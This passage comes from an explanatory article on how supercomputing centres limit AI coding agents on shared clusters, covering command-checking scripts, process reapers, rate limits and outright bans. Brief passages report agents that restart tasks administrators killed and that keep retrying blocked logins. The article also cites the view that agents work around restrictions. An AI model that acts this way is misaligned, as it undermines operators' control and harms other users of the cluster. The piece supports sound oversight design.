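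Before launch, USC's staff tested the script on hundreds of made-up actions to check whether it blocked, asked or allowed as intended. They then ran the agents through more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster during a maintenance window and adjusted the rules. This is more testing than any other centre has described for its agent rules, and it shows that the script handles the cases USC thought of.

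USC's description mentions no check on how often an agent queries Slurm or how widely it searches the file system. A script that checks one command at a time could probably catch a search that starts in the wrong folder. It would have more trouble with polling, because a single `squeue` is harmless and the script would have to count calls to notice that an agent had made 400 in an hour.

The safety layer also covers only the versions of Claude Code and Codex that USC supports. USC acknowledges that a hard boundary for the whole cluster would need network and credential controls too. Purdue withdrew its permission settings because of a similar limit. USATLAS (2026), a talk about a computing facility for physicists on CERN's ATLAS experiment, describes a setup closer to USC's, in which the facility distributes a list of safe commands to any harness that reads it. Partial coverage still seems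 worth having, because it applies when a student starts Claude Code in the usual way and gives it a vague request, which can cause plenty of trouble by accident.

### Scripts that kill processes

CSAIL, MIT's computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory, uses a simpler method, according to its *Agentic Coding Best Practices*. A script on the Slurm login nodes kills coding editors and agents, regardless of how much they use, because those machines are only for submitting jobs. CWRU, the computing service at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, has a similar written rule that agents are "no longer appropriate" on login nodes because they often use enough computing power to degrade those machines.

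MIT CSAIL considers the user's own laptop the right place to run an agent in almost every case, with the cluster running only the jobs. An agent that searches a million files on a laptop affects only the owner. If the agent needs to be near the data, the user can run it on a workstation or request a compute node through Slurm, preferably one without a GPU.

Boston University goes by processor time instead. Its "process reaper" predates any mention of agents in the university's guide and applies to everyone's programs. It kills a process on a login node if both of these conditions hold:

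C > 15 minutes and C / T > 0.25

C is the processor time the process has used, and T is the time since it started. A process that keeps eight cores busy for a minute uses eight minutes of processor time.

Three examples show how the rule works. The loads are invented, but the idle agent's age is the median for agent processes in the Harvard study.

A user leaves an idle agent open for 7.5 days (10,800 minutes), and it uses 1% of one core on average. Its total of 108 minutes of processor time is over the 15-minute limit, but the reaper doesn't kill it because its average use is below 25%. With the 15-minute limit alone, the reaper would have killed it after 25 hours.

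A single process training a model on eight cores reaches 15 minutes of processor time in just under two minutes, and its processor time is 800% of its lifetime. The reaper kills it at the next check.

An agent compiles a library with 2,000 source files. The build starts a new compiler process for each file and runs sixteen at once. Each process needs 20 seconds of processor time, so the build keeps sixteen cores busy for about 42 minutes and uses 667 minutes of processor time in total. The automatic limit doesn't kill any of the processes because none uses more than 20 seconds.

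| | Processor time | Share of lifetime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle agent, open for 7.5 days | 108 minutes | 1% | Survives |
| Training run on eight cores | 15 minutes, after 1 minute 53 seconds | 800% | Killed |
| Build with 2,000 compiler processes | 20 seconds each, 667 minutes in total | About 100% each | All survive |

The build uses 44 times as much processor time as the training run had used when the reaper stopped it. Someone editing a file on that login node would have much more reason to complain about the build than about the training run.

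Boston University's reaper may catch more than its published rule suggests. Its sample emails give some processor times as sums, such as "0 + 87" minutes for a process that had started another one. The second number is probably the time used by finished child processes, which Linux adds up under the process that started them. If the login-node reaper counts that time too, the `make` command that runs the build would pass 15 minutes of processor time after about one minute of elapsed time, and the reaper would kill it. The guide states the limit "on each process" and doesn't explain the sums.

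The problem matters for agents because they mostly run short processes. In *Agentic Ops*, a talk by staff of the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues (2026) report finding hundreds of copies of `ps`, a command that lists processes, on a login node at the same time, with a record of 477. Each copy normally finishes in a fraction of a second, so a 15-minute limit would probably never apply.

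MIT CSAIL's script makes the opposite mistakes. It would kill the idle agent, which was doing little harm, but leave the same build running if a person had started it by hand. There is still some reason to kill idle agents, because they take up memory, which Boston University's rule for login nodes doesn't cover.

A cap on each user's total CPU use handles the build better than either script. Under the 4-core limit at the Medical College of Wisconsin, the build would take 2 hours and 47 minutes instead of 42 minutes. The limit would kill no processes and would leave the rest of the node free.

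Boston University's other reapers work on compute nodes, where it is easier to tell what a job should be using. One kills jobs that use more processors than they requested. The university's example email concerns a job that used 17.1 processors instead of 16. Another reaper kills a job if all its GPUs have been idle for two hours, which turns part of a vague norm, to request only what a job needs, into a numerical limit. If an agent reserved a GPU and then read code for two hours without using it, the reaper would kill the job.

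### Which requests to count together

Limits on file requests are harder to design than limits on processor time. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* argues against counting requests by process or by account. Each command an agent runs is a new process, so a per-process count resets every few seconds. A per-account count combines all of a user's agents and jobs.

Suppose a centre allows each account 50,000 metadata operations a second. A student's training job is reading images and needs 40,000. Her agent then starts a parallel search that would use 64,000, the rate of the million-file search described earlier, bringing the total to 104,000. If the file system cuts both in proportion, the training job gets about 19,000, less than half of what it needs, and its GPUs spend much of their time waiting for images. To give the job its full 40,000 during the search, the centre would have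 to raise the limit to 104,000, which would no longer slow the search.

Limiting usage by account is reasonably fair to other people. The student's agent has slowed down her own job, but her colleagues can still read their files. Their only loss is that one of them could have used the GPUs that are sitting waiting. But limiting the whole account is a poor way to choose which of her programs should slow down, since the search could easily have waited and the job could not.

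A centre could instead count everything that one agent session starts as a single unit and count each Slurm job separately. Zheng and colleagues have already traced commands back to their harness, so this looks feasible on login nodes. It would be harder at the file system, which receives low-level requests that don't identify the session they came from. The researchers don't settle on a unit, but they propose more broadly that clusters recognise agents as a separate kind of user, with limits and tools made for the way they work.

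An automatic penalty can lock out the wrong people if it applies to an address rather than an account. At MIT CSAIL, a program called `sshguard` responds to repeated failed logins by blocking the internet address they came from. If a student's agent shares that address with her whole office, the block locks out everyone there.

### Agents that keep trying

Those blocks also show why an agent that hits a limit needs to be told what to do next. A person has to approve logins to CSAIL's machines on a second device, which an agent can't do. According to MIT CSAIL, an agent that fails to connect usually assumes the problem is temporary and tries again. The first block lasts two minutes, and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before.

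Suppose the agent starts failing at six on Friday evening and triggers a new block as soon as each one ends. The first ten blocks add up to about 34 hours. The eleventh starts early on Sunday morning and also lasts about 34 hours. The others in the office can't connect on Monday until after two in the afternoon, unless someone stops the agent and asks the staff to lift the block.

The doubling resembles exponential backoff, except that the system imposes the waits and the agent learns nothing from them. MIT CSAIL therefore gives users instructions to paste into their context files, telling the agent to stop after a failed connection, not to try another machine, and to ask the user to log in again.

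Killing a process can fail in the same way. Gilham and colleagues report "self-repairing agents" on Isambard-AI, whose tasks come back as soon as an administrator kills them. This makes it harder to work out which program is causing a problem. To the agent, a killed task may look like a crash, and restarting after a crash is often sensible. Boston University's reaper emails the user a clear explanation, with the limit and a link to the guide, but an agent that sees only a dead process could start the same training run again before the user opens the message.

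USC's block on `torchrun` avoids this because the agent gets the explanation with the refusal. A polling limit could do the same by answering an early query with the number of minutes to wait and the command that makes Slurm start the next job automatically.

Zheng and colleagues argue that checks belong in the system beneath the agent, because agents tend to work around restrictions. They suggest, among other things, a check on shell commands that would reject heavy computation on login nodes, much like USC's script. They consider that insufficient by itself, since the text of a command doesn't reveal everything a program will do once it runs. The operating system would have to enforce the limit when the program requests a file, memory or a network connection. A check that strict could block legitimate research, and they leave open how to avoid that.

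*Diamond Agent* puts its checks in a service between the agent and the clusters. Before the service chooses a machine, fixed rules check each request against the user's authorisation and remaining credit, the job's time limit and the site's policy. The checks protect the clusters only from work that goes through the service.

### The case for a ban and the case against

Zheng and colleagues reject bans because they think users would lose the benefits of agents, and that a ban would be difficult to enforce when agents use the same shell, file system and scheduler as people.

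The argument about enforcement is only partly convincing. The study itself identified agents by their harnesses, and MIT CSAIL's script identifies them well enough to kill them, so a centre can keep most agents off a particular login node. Arizona's ban is harder to enforce because it depends on whether a person is paying attention, which a list of processes doesn't show.

The benefits of agents are real but hard to measure. At Harvard, agents took a median of 16.3 minutes to inspect the results of a job, revise it and submit the next one, compared with 30.1 minutes for people. That suggests agents speed up the work, but it doesn't show that they lead to more or better research. The Isambard-AI team says it has not yet measured whether agents make its users more productive. Researchers at Arizona still get some of the benefit, since they can sit with an agent and approve its fixes. They lose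 the work it could do overnight, which is most of the reason to use one for a project like Dublin's.

The centres that restrict agents worry about unpredictable behaviour, accountability, and having too few staff to deal with the consequences. Unpredictability is a good reason to be careful, and the incidents at Anthropic support that concern. But unpredictability alone is not a reason to prefer a ban to USC's script, which blocks some of the worst actions and keeps a log.

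Strict and lenient centres also both hold users accountable for what their agents do. CHTC allows agents but warns that "The agent did it" is no excuse. Harvard FAS Research Computing also allows them, and makes users responsible if an agent leaks data that a legal agreement protects. But holding a student responsible for one of several thousand commands her agent ran is different from holding her responsible for a command she typed. Koch (2026), who helps researchers use CHTC's systems, complains that agents obscure what people are running. Arizona's approval rule at least gives users a chance to see a command before they become responsible for it.

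Limited staff may be the best reason for a small centre to choose a ban, though Arizona's policy doesn't mention staff numbers. Isambard-AI has about 3,800 users, more than 100 for every member of the team that runs it. One user accumulated about a billion files, and several other projects had more than 100 million each. Together they used up the file system's fixed supply of inodes, the records that hold each file's metadata. Gilham and colleagues don't attribute this to an agent. To deal with this handful of workloads, the staff had to set new quotas, write a tutorial and persuade users to delete hundreds of millions of files.

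A ban takes a few pages to write, while USC's safety layer required hundreds of test cases and needs maintenance as Claude Code and Codex change. Enforcing a ban also takes work, because someone has to look for violations and deal with the users whose work gets stopped. The Isambard-AI team decided against installing agents centrally because there were too many agents and new versions to support, but it hasn't banned them. It is writing "skills", short sets of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them, and testing an AI agent that drafts first replies to help requests.

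### Administrators' views in 2026

Administrators disagree about how to handle agents. In May, Clapham (2026) posted *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?* to a mailing list, asking how others were handling the risks. Clapham, who works at the Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, concluded that the community was split between keeping agents completely separate, refusing them, and going ahead with "hope as a strategy". In the same discussion, Sayed (2026) reported limiting how many processes agents can start and keeping a backup of critical data where no agent can reach it. Chris Dag, quoted in a reply by Hearns (2026), finds agents surprisingly useful for supporting clusters but reviews and runs their scripts by hand, and is "kinda terrified" of what less careful users might do.

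Lockwood counted at least nine sessions on agents at the supercomputing conference in November, and every one he attended was quite full. His impression was that agents had arrived before most centres were ready. Some of the most sophisticated centres were the least prepared, while some mid-sized ones with less experienced users had dealt with agents the most. Lockwood works for VAST Data, a storage company, and chose most of his sessions in advance, so this is an informed impression rather than a survey of centres.

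Some centres are trying approaches in between. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* encourages researchers in Finland to use agents and directs coding tools to a separate login server. If an agent overloads that server, people on the ordinary one can keep working, although a flood of status requests or file searches would still reach the shared scheduler and storage. Aalto's staff kill agents that threaten system stability, and the university may automate this if agents become disruptive.

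Ross recommends combining hard limits, context files, approved tools and training, since each has its own weakness. Hard limits apply to every agent and no user can opt out, but they're blunt and painful to tune. Ross worries most that any safeguard gives people a false sense of security, so that a user thinks "It didn't hit my quota, so it must be ok!" An agent could draw the same conclusion if the reaper never stops its sixteen-core build.

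Data on outcomes could settle some of these disagreements, and the centres probably have the records already. Boston University emails the owner of every process it kills, so it could count how many of those processes agents had started. Arizona could report how often its staff stopped an agent that turned out to be supervised. USC's log may be the most useful, because it records when the script asked the user for permission. If users approved nearly all of those requests within a second or two, they probably weren't reading them, and USC would do better to ask less often and block more.
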